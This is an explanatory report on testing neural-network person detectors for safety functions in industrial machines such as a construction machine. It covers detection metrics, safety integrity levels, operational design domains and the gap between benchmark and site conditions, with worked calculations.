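# Testing machine-learning vision systems in safety-relevant industrial products: why benchmark methods fall short and what a company needs before relying on them

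## What a perception system is and what a test of it must show

Many machines now use a neural network to interpret images from their cameras. The network and the software that prepares the images and processes the outputs form a perception component, which turns sensor data into statements such as "person at 6 m". In a car, a warehouse truck or an excavator, a wrong or missing statement can lead to people being harmed, so the manufacturer has to test the component before selling the product. Researchers have proposed many test methods. Zhang, Harman and colleagues (2019), in *Machine Learning Testing*, surveyed 144 papers on testing machine-learning systems and found that 85% had appeared since 2016. Researchers usually try such methods on benchmarks, which are public collections of labelled images with a fixed way of scoring.

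One example product is a construction machine with one camera that delivers 10 images a second. The system must detect anyone within 10 m of the machine and warn the driver within 300 ms. It has a learned part and a programmed part, which sounds a buzzer. *From Failure to Alignment* (2026) gives a car example with the same split, in which a trained pedestrian detector passes its output to a braking controller with fixed logic.

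The time limit alone restricts how often the network can miss a person. Images arrive 100 ms apart, so a person who steps over the 10 m line just after one exposure first appears inside the zone in the next image, up to 100 ms later. If computing takes 80 ms, a detection in that image triggers a warning after 180 ms, and a detection in the following image triggers one after 280 ms. A detection in the third image is too late. If the programmers require detections in two consecutive images before the buzzer sounds, to suppress false alarms, a single miss in either of the first two images makes the warning too late.

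### How engineers train a detector, and what it returns

Engineers build a vision system that recognises people by training it on example images instead of writing rules. They collect the images, annotators draw a rectangle (the bounding box) around every person, and a training program fits a network to the annotated images. The network is a long chain of arithmetic operations whose outcome depends on adjustable numbers, the weights. A modern network may have hundreds of millions of weights, according to *Safely Entering the Deep* (Borg, Englund and colleagues, 2018). In each training step, the program runs some images through the network, computes an error from the difference between the network's boxes and the annotators' boxes, and shifts the weights slightly to reduce the error. After many passes over the images, engineers fix the weights and put them into the product.

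Engineers divide their labelled images by purpose, and the EU's AI Act has legal definitions for each part, which the European Commission's *Article 3* page reproduces. Training data fit the weights. Validation data serve to tune whatever training does not adjust by itself, such as the size of the network. Testing data serve for an independent evaluation before the system goes on the market or into service. The independence is easy to lose. A team that scores five versions on its testing data and ships the best one has used those data for tuning, and the winner's score will on average be too good. (Safety engineers use "validation" for something else, the confirmation that a finished product meets its purpose, which causes a good deal of confusion in meetings.)

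For each image, the trained detector returns a list of boxes, each with a class such as "person" or "vehicle" and a confidence score between 0 and 1. The score can be treated as a probability only if someone has checked it against data. Detectors tend to return several overlapping boxes for one person, so post-processing keeps the highest-scoring box and deletes its near-duplicates. It then drops every box below a confidence threshold set by the engineers. In the construction machine, further software estimates the distance to each detected object, for instance from the image row where the box's lower edge meets the ground.

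### How a benchmark scores it

To score a detector, the tester first decides whether each box it draws matches a labelled person. The usual criterion is intersection over union (IoU), which is the area the detector's box and the labelled box share, divided by the total area they cover. If the labelled box is 40 pixels wide and 100 high, and the detector's box is identical except that it stops 20 pixels above the feet, the boxes share 3,200 pixels and together cover 4,000, so the IoU is 0.8. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the detector's box counts as correct.

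Precision is the share of the detector's boxes that are correct, and recall is the share of labelled persons that it finds. Suppose the test images contain 60 labelled persons and detector A returns 72 boxes, 54 of them correct. Its precision is 54/72 = 0.75 and its recall is 54/60 = 0.90, so it misses 10% of the labelled persons (its miss rate). The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × 0.75 × 0.90 / (0.75 + 0.90) = 0.82. Detector B returns 50 boxes, 45 of them correct. Its precision is 0.90, its recall is 0.75, and its F1 score is also 0.82. But the number of people missed is what matters next to a moving machine, and B misses 15 while A misses six.

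Precision and recall both change with the confidence threshold. Average precision (AP) covers all thresholds at once. Take four labelled persons and five boxes, sorted by confidence:

| Confidence | Correct? | Precision down to this row | Recall down to this row |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.95 | yes | 1.00 | 0.25 |
| 0.90 | yes | 1.00 | 0.50 |
| 0.70 | no | 0.67 | 0.50 |
| 0.60 | yes | 0.75 | 0.75 |
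| 0.40 | no | 0.60 | 0.75 |

AP is the area under the curve of precision against recall, using at each level of recall the highest precision reached at that level or above. Up to a recall of 0.50 the precision is 1.00, which contributes 0.50. Between 0.50 and 0.75 it is 0.75, which contributes 0.19. Above 0.75 it is zero, because the detector never finds the fourth person. The AP is therefore 0.69. Mean average precision (mAP) is the mean of the APs over all classes. If the same detector reaches an AP of 0.90 on vehicles, its mAP over the two classes is 0.79, which partly hides the weak result on people.

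A product, however, uses one threshold. If the engineers set it to 0.65, the detector in the table finds two of the four people, whatever its AP.

A detector's AP also depends on the IoU threshold and the size of the objects. COCO, a widely used benchmark, averages AP over ten IoU thresholds from 0.50 to 0.95 and also reports it by object size, as listed in *Comparative analysis of deep learning image detection algorithms*. In the same comparison, YOLO, a detector that processes the image in a single pass, has an AP of 0.568 at an IoU threshold of 0.50 and 0.337 averaged over the ten thresholds. Its averaged AP is 0.496 for large objects and 0.152 for small ones. Small objects, which COCO defines as covering less than 32 × 32 pixels, include people far from the camera.

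A predicted box with a higher IoU is also not necessarily safer. *Logically Sound Arguments for the Effectiveness of ML Safety Measures* (2021) starts from the hazard that the system fails to properly identify an unobstructed pedestrian within a certain distance, and proposes counting a detection as safe only if the predicted box fully contains the labelled one. The box that stopped above the feet is unsafe by that rule, despite its IoU of 0.8. A larger box of 60 × 120 pixels around the same person is safe, although its IoU is only 0.56 and it would fail at a threshold of 0.75. If the construction machine's software estimates distance from the lower edge of the box, cutting off the feet makes the person appear further away.

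### Why ordinary software testing does not carry over

Testing ordinary software starts from a specification. If a controller must open a valve above 300 bar, a tester tries 299, 300 and 301 bar, looks up the correct response to each in the specification, and records which program statements the tests executed.

For perception there is no such specification. In *An Analysis of ISO 26262*, Salay, Queiroz and Czarnecki (2017) found that the functional safety standard for road vehicles rests on the assumption that engineers can fully specify what each component does. Following Spanfelner and colleagues, they wrote that recognising a pedestrian may be "inherently unspecifiable". The *White Paper Machine Learning in Certified Systems* (2021) tries starting from a dictionary, which defines a pedestrian as a person going on foot and so leaves out anyone in a wheelchair. Using "person" instead would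 include them, but the dictionary explains "person" by "human", and the chain of definitions never reaches anything a program could check. A rule about legs, torso, arms and head doesn't help either because, as *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software* (2018) points out, those parts need definitions in terms of pixels, which are just as hard to give. On a building site, such a rule would also exclude a man standing chest-deep in a trench.

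In practice the labelled images fill the gap, so the *White Paper* treats the data set as part of the specification, which must be as correct and complete as the rest. If annotators left kneeling workers out of both the training and the testing data, a network that never detects a kneeling worker can still get a perfect test score.

Partial specifications are still possible. Salay and colleagues suggest, for example, that a system could discard any "pedestrian" more than nine feet tall. *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety* (2026) describes a more ambitious substitute, the perception contract, which defines the set of outputs allowed from the component for each true state of the system. Engineers can then prove properties of the whole system, such as that a car stays in its lane. The proof covers only the part of the environment where the network satisfies the contract, so somebody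 still has to establish how large that part is.

Statement coverage fails for the simpler reason that the program running a network executes essentially the same lines for every image, and only the numbers differ. In the experiments of *DeepXplore* (2017), ten randomly picked inputs were enough to execute every line of code for each of 15 networks. The same inputs activated fewer than 34% of the units in each network, and under 4% in the three driving networks. This share of activated units, called neuron coverage, is one proposed replacement for code coverage. Testers of ordinary software assume that inputs which exercise the same code behave alike, but *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) argues that this assumption breaks down for networks. For example, in *Testing Deep Learning Models* (Ahuja, Gotlieb and Spieker, 2022), mirroring a photograph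 of a white shark from left to right changed a publicly distributed image classifier's answer to "washbasin".

Salay and colleagues reviewed the software techniques in the road-vehicle standard and found that many techniques that treat a component as a closed box, such as testing boundary values or guessing likely errors, work for a neural network without modification. Techniques that require reading the code have to be adapted or have no counterpart for networks.

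### What research test methods try to supply

A test method for networks has to replace what the specification and the coverage figure used to provide. The tester needs inputs, obtained by sampling recordings or generating images, and correct answers to compare the outputs with, which software testers call an oracle. Annotators can supply these answers by hand, which costs money. Some methods avoid labels by checking a known relation between outputs. For example, mirroring an image should mirror the positions of the boxes. A violation reveals a fault, but as Ahuja and colleagues note, both answers may be wrong.

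Testers also need to know when to stop. In their 2019 comparison, Zhang and colleagues list coverage and mutation score (the share of deliberately planted bugs that the tests find) as measures of whether ordinary software has been tested enough, but for machine learning their entry is "unknown". Researchers have proposed many rival coverage measures for neural networks to fill that gap. Finally, labelling costs money, so testers want to know which images to label first. The camera on the construction machine produces 1.44 million images in a 40-hour week, and a company will label only a small fraction of them. Test selection methods propose an order for labelling them.

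A single method rarely covers all of this, and its design limits what it can find. *Tutorials on Testing Neural Networks* (Berthier, Sun and colleagues, 2021) describes tools built from a coverage criterion, a way of generating inputs and an oracle, which typically compares the output for a new image with the output for a very similar image that the network already classifies correctly. Such a tool can find outputs that flip after a tiny change in the image, but not the kneeling worker if the collection has no similar image.

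### Safety functions and their levels

A safety function is one whose failure can lead to injury. The EU Machinery Regulation (text on EUR-Lex) uses the term for a function that fulfils a protective measure, such as warning the driver about a person nearby. It defines a safety component, expressly including software, as something placed on the market independently. That would cover a camera kit for retrofitting. The AI Act's definition lacks this condition, so it also covers a camera built in by the machine maker. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* amended both laws in July 2026, so a manufacturer should work from the current wording.

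Industrial standards grade safety functions by how much people's safety depends on them. The safety integrity level (SIL) comes from IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, and runs from 1 to 4. The performance level (PL) comes from ISO 13849-1, a standard for machine controls, and runs from a to e. Engineers derive the required level from a risk assessment, based broadly on how severe the injury would be, how often people are exposed, and whether they could avoid it. Carmakers use a related scale, the ASIL, which runs from A to D. A higher level requires fewer dangerous failures and more rigorous development. For example, PL d and SIL 2 both require that a continuously operating function average less than one dangerous failure per million hours.

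These failure rates concern hardware that breaks at random. The standards prescribe working methods to prevent design faults, but Borg and colleagues found that two staples in the car industry, code reviews and exhaustive coverage tests, do not apply to neural networks. Neither the failure rates nor these methods cover a detector that misses a worker in low sun. The camera, processor and program all work as designed, but the network returns no bounding box for the worker. Salay and colleagues conclude that designers have to assume a learned component will fail periodically and can only estimate statistically how often. A performance level for the control unit does not provide that estimate.

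The perception component therefore needs its own numerical requirement. In *Towards a Framework to Manage Perceptual Uncertainty for Safe Automated Driving*, Czarnecki and Salay (2019) ask that a perception requirement state the detection range, the timing and the permitted uncertainty. The requirement for the construction machine so far states the range and the timing, but no limit on misses. *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance* (2025) shows how to derive such a limit from the safety analysis of the whole system, using a component that detects a sign while an aircraft taxis. The component's probability of failing to confirm the sign must be less than 2 in 10,000 per taxi operation. This limit applies to the whole operation rather than to each of the several images the component processes during it. For the construction machine, the corresponding unit is the encounter,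 one continuous episode with a person in the danger zone.

A test can only estimate whether the component stays below such a limit. Zhang and colleagues define the correctness of a model h as E(h) = Pr[h(x) = c(x)], the probability that its output equals the true answer c(x) for an input x from the data it will meet in future. Nobody has those data yet, so the tester takes m images and reports the fraction that the model gets right. This fraction is a sound estimate of the probability only if the images come from the conditions of use, the labels are correct, and m is large enough for the rate in question. For a result to count as right, the driver must also get the warning in time. The tested weights must be the ones delivered, because retraining can produce a different network even on the same images. Before the first machine goes to a building site, someone at the manufacturer has to take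 responsibility for deciding whether the test meets these conditions and justifies putting the product into use.

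## Stating what the system must detect and under which conditions

The requirement for the construction machine still lacks a limit on missed detections and a description of the conditions in which the system must work. To fill these gaps, engineers first analyse the hazards of the whole machine and write a safety requirement for each one. They then decide how much of each requirement the perception component must fulfil, describe the conditions of use, and finally turn the result into statements that a tester can find true or false.

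*Dependable Person Detection using AI in Industrial Environments* (Kurzidem, Matic-Flierl et al., 2026) applies these steps to a factory hall. The team, from the German research institute Fraunhofer IKS, recreated the situation in its own laboratory. A robot arm stands in the middle of the hall, trained workers walk around it, sometimes carrying boxes, and driverless vehicles deliver goods. Three ceiling cameras monitor the area. The arm must stop when a person comes near, but it should keep working when only a vehicle does, because the team did not regard a collision between arm and vehicle as a safety hazard.

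### From the hazard to a requirement on the whole machine

The team assessed the risks following ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, and ISO 13849-1. Their top-level requirement is "Improbable forceful collision of robot-arm with human personnel". It doesn't mention cameras or a network, so the engineers can meet part of it by other means, such as fixed guards.

For the construction machine, one hazard is that it reverses into somebody the driver hasn't seen. A calculation with illustrative figures for the machine and driver shows whether 10 m is far enough. The machine reverses at 5 km/h, or 1.4 m/s, and a person walks towards it at 1.6 m/s, so the gap closes by 3.0 m every second. It shrinks by 0.9 m in the 300 ms before the warning, by another 4.5 m if the driver takes 1.5 s to react, and by a further 2.3 m if the machine then needs one second to stop. The total is 7.7 m,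 which leaves a margin of 2.3 m. If the warning comes a second late, the gap shrinks by another 3.0 m and the machine hits the person.

At 10 km/h the same calculation gives 10.9 m, even if the machine still stops within a second. The requirement must therefore include a maximum reversing speed, a need that examining the detector alone would not reveal.

### The share of the perception component

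The Fraunhofer team divided their top-level requirement into sub-goals for the mechanical parts, the software logic and the network. The network must keep its rate of false negatives (persons it misses) "sufficiently low" within the stated conditions of use. Kurzidem and colleagues consider it impossible to derive definite performance requirements for the network at the outset. Without a full specification of a person, engineers learn where the network fails only by testing it. The researchers propose starting with an incomplete specification and revising it after each round of data collection, testing and repair, a cycle they take from ISO/PAS 8800, a document on AI in road vehicles.

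This is convincing for the detailed requirements, such as how well the network must detect people carrying boxes, but less so for the overall limit on misses. How many misses are tolerable depends on the machine and the people around it, and the engineers of the aircraft taxiing system in the previous section derived their limit from a safety analysis. A company that waits for the first test results before setting a limit will be tempted to choose one its network already meets.

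Suppose the construction machine's manufacturer accepts a missing or late warning in 10 of every 10,000 encounters. It allots 8 of these to the perception component and 2 to the controller, wiring and buzzer. If people enter the danger zone 20 times an hour, the perception component may miss someone about once every 62 hours of work. By comparison, hardware rated PL d must average less than one dangerous failure per million hours. With a limit of 8 in 10,000, the camera can assist a driver who still looks behind him, but the manufacturer cannot treat it in the hazard analysis as a substitute for looking or for a barrier.

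Carmakers and their suppliers find this step difficult too. *Requirements Engineering for Automotive Perception Systems* (Habibullah, Heyn and colleagues, 2023) reports on seven group interviews with 19 people from five companies in the Swedish car industry. Breaking requirements down came up in all seven interviews, and 90% of the participants discussed it. One participant described dividing a limit of one collision in a billion hours among the parts of the system. Others said that this works down to a certain level but fails at the network, and that deriving requirements for the training data and their labels is even harder. One asked whether 100% recall would be good enough if precision was only 50%.

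*Automotive Perception Software Development* (Heyn, Habibullah and colleagues, 2023), which also deals with inconsistent labels, draws on the same 19 interviews, so the two papers count as one body of evidence. The five companies were three carmakers, a supplier and an annotation firm. One interviewee said that customers typically demand that he never miss a pedestrian. No finite test can confirm that, so he breaks the demand down into feasible requirements for each component. The interviewees kept their numerical targets confidential, so a machine builder cannot learn from these studies what the car industry accepts.

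### The operational design domain

A limit on misses means little until somebody states the conditions in which it applies. These conditions form the operational design domain (ODD), a term from automated driving. The Fraunhofer team sorted theirs under three headings: environment (such as dust, light and temperature), dynamic elements (people, vehicles and the things people carry) and scenery (such as the background and whatever may block the view). Every entry has the same five fields. Their published example is the speed at which people move:

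| Field | Content |
| --- | --- |
| Attribute | Dynamic element |
| Aspect | Human person |
| Category | Speed of movement |
| Limits | Walking 1,600 mm/s; extremities 2,000 mm/s; acceleration 2,000 mm/s² |
| Assumption | The limits apply to all personnel covered by the safety function |

A tester can use these limits directly by having someone walk into the area at 1.6 m/s. The assumption that nobody moves faster needs as much attention, because a running worker is outside the ODD but still in the hall with the robot. Either the operator must prevent running or the engineers must raise the limit.

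Engineers of industrial products can't simply copy an ODD written for cars. Kurzidem and colleagues point out that standardised ODD descriptions exist for automated driving but not for industrial automation. They borrowed the structure from a British specification for automated vehicles and consulted standards on climate and human body measurements. They also assumed that separate measures deal with vibration. That assumption is reasonable for a ceiling camera but doubtful for a camera on an excavator.

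Farm machinery is closer to the example. In *Toward an Agricultural Operational Design Domain* (2025), Felske, Redenius and colleagues, from the machine maker CLAAS and two universities, derive the ODD from the functional requirements, the system's capabilities and the hazard analysis. They add a heading for the work process, since a farm machine changes the field while it works. An excavator also changes its surroundings, by raising dust and digging the trench in which a worker later stands half hidden. They also describe a mining-industry document, PR-5A, which covers dust, lighting, terrain, reversing, start-up and encounters with pedestrians, and stresses that the conditions depend on the site. A construction machine manufacturer could take its first list of conditions from PR-5A. Felske and colleagues then check the ODD against scenarios and revise it until it stops changing, though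 they demonstrate this on constructed examples. *Agricultural Industry Initiatives on Autonomy* (2025) describes a working group at VDMA, the German machine builders' association, that is writing guidelines for testing sensors that detect people.

ASAM OpenODD, a standard format for ODDs, has two modes for handling conditions that aren't listed. In restrictive mode, anything unlisted is outside the ODD, and in permissive mode, anything unlisted is inside it. If the posture entry lists only standing and walking, a kneeling worker is outside a restrictive ODD, and the manufacturer has promised nothing about detecting him. Permissive mode is safer for people's posture and clothing, which the manufacturer can't control, because it leaves the manufacturer responsible for testing. Restrictive mode works well for the mounting of the camera.

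The limits also change as tests reveal what the system can do. A safety engineer interviewed by Heyn and colleagues said his team repeatedly feeds problematic events back into the design and restricts the function until the remaining events are acceptable. Measurements can set such a limit. *Person Detection and Tracking from an Overhead Crane LiDAR* (2026) evaluates person detection with a laser scanner on a crane and splits the results by distance to find out where the system might be usable. But every restriction makes somebody else responsible for the excluded cases. If the manufacturer of a construction machine excludes kneeling workers because the detector misses them, the site manager has to keep kneeling workers out of the danger zone, which he can't do on most sites.

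### Six entries for the construction machine

The following entries cover six conditions. The limits are illustrative, and a manufacturer would have to justify its own. A "walk-in" is a staged encounter in which a person crosses the 10 m line.

| Condition | Limit | Assumption | Test |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Light | 50 to 100,000 lux on the person, including a low sun behind them | Work lights keep the area above 50 lux after dark | Walk-ins at 50 lux, in full sun and against a low sun |
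| Clothing | Any, including dark rainwear and full protective suits | Some people on site will not wear a high-visibility vest | Walk-ins in a vest, in dark rainwear and in a white suit, scored separately |
| Posture | Any in which the body reaches at least 0.5 m above the ground | The driver walks round the machine before starting and finds anyone lying down | The machine reverses towards people (or dummies) who kneel, crouch or bend |
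| Occlusion | Up to half of the body hidden, including the feet | Site rules keep tall stacks of material out of the danger zone | People behind a pallet and waist-deep in a trench; the tester also checks the reported distance |
| Mounting height | 2.0 to 2.6 m above the ground | The fitter measures the height and enters it to within 5 cm | Walk-ins with the camera at 2.0 m and at 2.6 m |
| Dirt on the lens | No single patch larger than 0.1% of the image | Software finds larger patches and asks the driver to clean the lens | Dust, mud and water drops at the limit, placed where a person at 10 m appears |

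Several of these entries differ from a first draft because of simple arithmetic. The software needs the camera's height to convert the image row of a person's feet into a distance. If it assumes 2.3 m but the fitter has mounted the camera at 2.0 m, it places a person who is 10 m away at 11.5 m. The buzzer then sounds at 8.7 m instead of 10 m, and more than half of the 2.3 m safety margin is lost. The fitter therefore has to enter the measured height. An error of 5 cm in that measurement still shifts the estimate by about 25 cm at 10 m, but the engineers can compensate for this by setting the warning to sound slightly earlier.

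A first draft of the requirement might have allowed dirt to cover 10% of the image. In a 1,280 × 720 pixel image with a 90° horizontal field of view, a person standing 10 m away is roughly 115 pixels high and 32 wide, or 0.4% of the image. A single splash of mud could hide the whole person while covering far less than 10% of the image.

The assumptions need checking in the same way. A driver who walks round the machine will find a person already lying there, but not one who trips behind it an hour later. In the previous section's example of a man standing chest-deep in a trench, about a third of his body is visible, so he falls outside the occlusion limit. Either the hazard analysis has to name another protection for him or the limit has to be raised.

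The engineers can now combine the entries with the time limit into a testable statement. For example, when the camera is 2.0 m above the ground, the light is 50 lux and the person wears dark rainwear, the component reports the person in at least one of the first two images taken after they cross the 10 m line. The statement is either true or false for each walk-in. Across all encounters within the ODD, it may be false in at most 8 of 10,000. The engineers also need a limit on false alarms, since a system that reports a person in every image would otherwise pass.

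Testing each entry separately isn't enough, because conditions interact. The component may cope with a low sun and with a dusty lens but fail when the sun shines on the dust. Three values for each of the six conditions already give 729 combinations. In *Defining Operational Conditions for Safety-Critical AI-Based Systems from Data* (2026), Christensen, Köster and colleagues distinguish the ranges of the parameters from the relations between them, and argue that experts can often state the ranges but hardly ever all the relations. They propose computing the ODD from recordings instead. Each recorded condition becomes a point, and a bell-shaped function around point i gives any new condition x a value αᵢ(x), which is 1 at the point itself and falls towards 0 with distance. The values combine to

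α(x) = 1 − ∏(1 − αᵢ(x)),

and x belongs to the ODD if α(x) reaches a chosen threshold. If two recordings lie close to x and give it 0.6 and 0.5, the result is 1 − 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.8.

Christensen and colleagues tried this on synthetic data and an aviation case. The method suits light and dirt, which can be measured on a numerical scale, better than clothing or posture. Somebody also has to decide which recordings count as inside, and a combination the company never recorded stays outside even if it is common on building sites.

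### Human eyesight as a yardstick

*If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) uses human performance to set how much frost, blur or darkness a component should tolerate. If a change to an image doesn't affect a human's decision, it shouldn't affect the network's either.

The first step is to measure how much an image has changed. Visual information fidelity (VIF), a published measure of image quality, equals 1 if the altered image is as good as the original and falls towards 0 as it gets worse. The visual change is Δv = 1 − VIF, except that Δv is 0 if people can't see the change or if it improves the image.

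In the experiment, about 2,000 people recruited online saw images for 200 ms each and chose between "car" and "not car". The researchers tested eight alterations, including frost, blur, noise and changes in brightness. For each, they used 1,000 pairs of original and altered images and showed every image to five people, which gave 80,000 answers in total. They then sorted the pairs by Δv and looked for the point at which people did significantly worse than on the originals. This threshold is 0.84 for frost and 0.98 for blur, so people still recognise cars in very blurred pictures.

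The thresholds lead to two requirements. Under *correctness-preservation*, the network must perform at least as well on images altered up to the threshold as on the originals. Under *prediction-preservation*, which can be checked without labels, the network must keep its answer as often on images altered up to a second threshold as it does on barely altered ones. The researchers derive this second threshold from how often people keep their answers.

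Hu and colleagues tested 13 trained image classifiers, and none met the requirements with 95% confidence. The shortfalls varied a lot. ResNet50 fell from 99.5% to 99.1% correct under noise, a drop smaller than its statistical uncertainty, so the test did not demonstrate that the network met the requirement, but did not show that it failed either. Another network fell from 99.4% to 91.3% when the researchers changed the contrast of low-resolution images. The later paper *Assessing Visually-Continuous Corruption Robustness of Neural Networks Relative to Human Performance* (2024) reports a larger gap between humans and networks than earlier work had detected, especially for blur.

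For a safety function, though, human ability may be the wrong standard. The construction machine has a camera because drivers overlook people. At dusk, when people start to miss a figure in dark clothing, the requirement no longer applies, and the machine is as dangerous as it was without the camera. Correctness-preservation is also relative, so a detector that misses 10% of people in clear images meets it if it also misses 10% in frost. Someone who glimpses a single photograph for 200 ms is also a weaker standard than a driver who keeps watching the area. Hu and colleagues mention the opposite worry, that human performance may seem too hard for networks to match.

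Neither requirement can therefore replace the limit on missed encounters, but both are useful alongside it, for example in deciding how much blur from a dusty lens the tests should include. A company would need its own participants, because the thresholds hold only for images similar to those in the experiment. The viewing time is modest, since 5,000 glimpses of 0.2 s add up to 1,000 s per alteration.

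### The Fraunhofer team's first measurement

Kurzidem and colleagues quantified "sufficiently low" as performance level b, which requires fewer than 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour. Their test set contained 2,520 images with 7,532 labelled people, and the detector missed 1,897 of them, or about 25%. They deliberately included difficult cases, such as people who were partly hidden or fully covered by clothing, so the miss rate in normal operation may be lower.

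The team then argued that the system doesn't have to rely on a single image. If the detector misses a person in one image with probability 0.2518, and the misses are independent, it misses the person in all n consecutive images with probability 0.2518ⁿ. For n = 9 this is 4 × 10⁻⁶, which is below 10⁻⁵, so the team concluded that combining nine images would satisfy the requirement.

The calculation compares a probability per nine images with a limit per hour. To convert one into the other, the team would need to know how often people approach the robot. At 20 approaches an hour, with nine images for each, the expected rate is 8 × 10⁻⁵ per hour, which is eight times the limit. Meeting the limit would take eleven images per approach. The robot also has to wait for the images. At 10 images a second, the ninth comes 0.8 s after the first, and a person walking at 1.6 m/s covers 1.3 m in that time.

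The assumption of independence is the bigger problem. Kurzidem and colleagues state that the argument holds only without systematic errors, but they report three groups of them. The detector has trouble with people partly hidden behind a box they carry, with unusual poses such as bending down to tie a shoe, and with unexpected appearance such as a fire protection suit. A person tying a shoe looks much the same in nine consecutive images, so a detector that misses them in the first will probably miss them in the ninth.

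The team uses the three camera angles to detect hidden people and a conventional motion-detection program to detect people in unusual poses. For unexpected clothing, they suggest more varied training data. The motion detector can't detect someone who is lying still, and on a moving excavator it would have to work with images in which everything moves. The team advises against relying on mean average precision, which can be high even when systematic errors remain, and recommends counting misses directly.

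If no remedy is good enough, they say, the parties have to renegotiate the requirement. The construction machine's time limit allows only two images. Even if misses were independent, a detector like Fraunhofer's would miss a person in both with a probability of 6.3%, while the requirement permits only 0.08%. The manufacturer could limit the reversing speed to 3 km/h. With the same safety margin, the warning could then take about 0.8 s, which is enough for seven images, and the probability would fall to 0.006% if misses were independent. But if the network doesn't recognise a worker in rainwear, it would still miss them in all seven images.

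## How benchmark conditions differ from conditions of use

Manufacturers usually build a person detector by adapting a network that scored well on a public benchmark. Their engineers need to know how much of that performance the network will keep on a building site. This depends on how the benchmark's images differ from those the machine will record, and on what the engineers change to make the network run on the machine.

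| | Usual benchmark practice | Product condition | What the test misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Camera and lens | Photographs from many cameras | One wide-angle camera | People who appear smaller or distorted |
| Mounting | Pictures taken near eye level | Camera 2.0 to 2.6 m up, tilted down | People seen from above |
| Resolution | One input size for all methods | Input size limited by computing time | Distant people after shrinking |
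| Image processing in the camera | Finished photographs | Automatic exposure, noise reduction and compression | Dark or smeared figures |
| Network | Full precision on a large processor | Compressed version on a small one | Scores that slip below the threshold, late results |
| Time | Separate pictures | Video at 10 images a second | Misses that last a whole encounter |
| Rare objects and postures | Whatever the photographers captured | Kneeling, bending and protective suits every day | High miss rates in small groups |
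| Class balance | People or defects in many images | Nobody in most images | The number of false alarms per shift |
| Labels | Labelled and checked images | Unlabelled recordings, some wrong labels | Damage from bad training labels |
| Site | One fixed collection | Surroundings that change every week | Backgrounds and lighting that appear later |
| Origin of the network | Published code and weights | A closed file from a supplier | Unknown training data, changes between versions |

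### How the camera changes a person's image

A person standing 10 m from the construction machine's camera is about 115 pixels high and 32 wide, as the previous section calculated for a lens with a 90° field of view. If the manufacturer switches to a 120° lens to cover more of the surroundings, the same person is only about 66 pixels high and 18 wide, even without the distortion such lenses add. If engineers instead keep the original lens but halve the image's width and height so that the network finishes in time, the person is reduced to 58 × 16 pixels. With an area of about 920 pixels, the person then counts as a small object in COCO, and the YOLO detector in the first section did much worse on small objects than on large ones.

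The camera's mounting height changes how a person appears in the image. From 2.3 m up, the camera views the feet of someone 10 m away at a downward angle of 13°, but the feet of someone 2 m away at 49°. The closer person, who is in more danger, appears as a helmet and shoulders with short legs underneath, a view that is rare in photographs taken at eye level.

The camera's software then alters the image before the network receives it. When a low sun is in the picture, the software shortens the exposure, and a person in front of the sun becomes a dark shape. In poor light it lengthens the exposure, so movement blurs the image more. An excavator turning at 10 revolutions a minute swings its camera through 2° during an exposure of 1/30 s, which smears everything over about 22 pixels, two thirds of the width of a person at 10 m. The robot that collected images on an active building site for *Are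 Open-Vocabulary Models Ready for Detection of MEP Elements on Construction Sites* (2025) also recorded objects blurred by motion or partly hidden. A firmware update to the camera can change the exposure rules or the noise reduction even when the network stays the same.

### Small processors and bought networks

Researchers often store each weight as a 32-bit number. Small processors work faster with 8-bit integers, so engineers round every weight to one of 256 values, which is called quantisation. If the weights in a layer run from −1 to 1, neighbouring values are 0.008 apart and rounding shifts a weight by up to 0.004. Many of these errors cancel out, but the confidence scores still change. With a threshold of 0.65, a person who scored 0.66 before quantisation may score 0.64 afterwards, and the software discards the box. Average precision may hardly change, because it depends on the order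 of the scores, not their exact values. The manufacturer therefore has to test the compressed network with the product's threshold and on the product's processor.

Another option is to train a small network from scratch. *A Light in the Dark* (Harl, Herchenbach and colleagues, 2022) describes doing this for a manufacturer of solar wafers, using 4,341 infrared images in eight classes, one for good wafers and seven for problems such as cracks and splinters. The images were shrunk from 1,024 × 1,024 to 256 × 256 pixels. The network, with 1.7 million weights, classified 97.1% of the test images correctly and took 0.5 ms per image. VGG16, a widely used network with 138 million weights that the team adapted to the wafers, reached 99.0% in 9.1 ms. Harl and colleagues call the small network competitive, which is fair for accuracy, but it makes nearly three times as many errors as VGG16.

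A company that buys a network often receives only a file that takes an image and returns bounding boxes, so it cannot find out whether the supplier trained the network on the benchmark quoted in the sales brochure. In *From Benchmarks to Reality*, Heckler-Kram, Vaidya and colleagues (2025) raise this problem for large pretrained models, whose training data outsiders cannot check for the test images. They recommend judging such models on a company's own unpublished images. The buyer also needs the supplier's agreement not to change the weights without notice, since an update can invalidate the test result.

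### What the test images contain

Benchmarks made of separate images count each labelled person once per image. On video from a machine, this method gives the most weight to people who stay in view longest. At ten images per second, a worker who stands near the machine for ten minutes appears in 6,000 images, while one who steps behind it for one second appears in 10. A detector that finds the first worker in every image and never finds the second has a per-image recall of 99.8%, but it misses one of the two encounters.

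The mix of postures matters in the same way. Suppose a detector finds 95% of upright people and 40% of kneeling people. Its recall is 94% in a benchmark where 1% of the people kneel, but 84% on a site where 20% kneel, even with the same network and camera. An average can also hide a weak class in real data, such as the solar wafer images, where only 79 of the 4,341 images show splinters. Harl and colleagues weighted their average by class size, so a network that missed every splinter could still have a recall of 0.98.

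The share of a detector's reports that are false depends on how often people appear in its images. Suppose a detector reports a person in 90% of the images that contain one and in 1% of the empty ones. If half the benchmark images contain people, about 1% of its reports are false. If only one image in 1,000 does, 92% are false, and the camera on the construction machine produces about 14,400 false reports in a 40-hour week, so a driver would soon disconnect the buzzer.

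Labels are also worse outside a benchmark. If a hurried annotator overlooks a worker behind a pallet, training treats that worker as background and shifts the model's weights towards not detecting people in similar positions.

### The re-created test sets of 2018 and 2019

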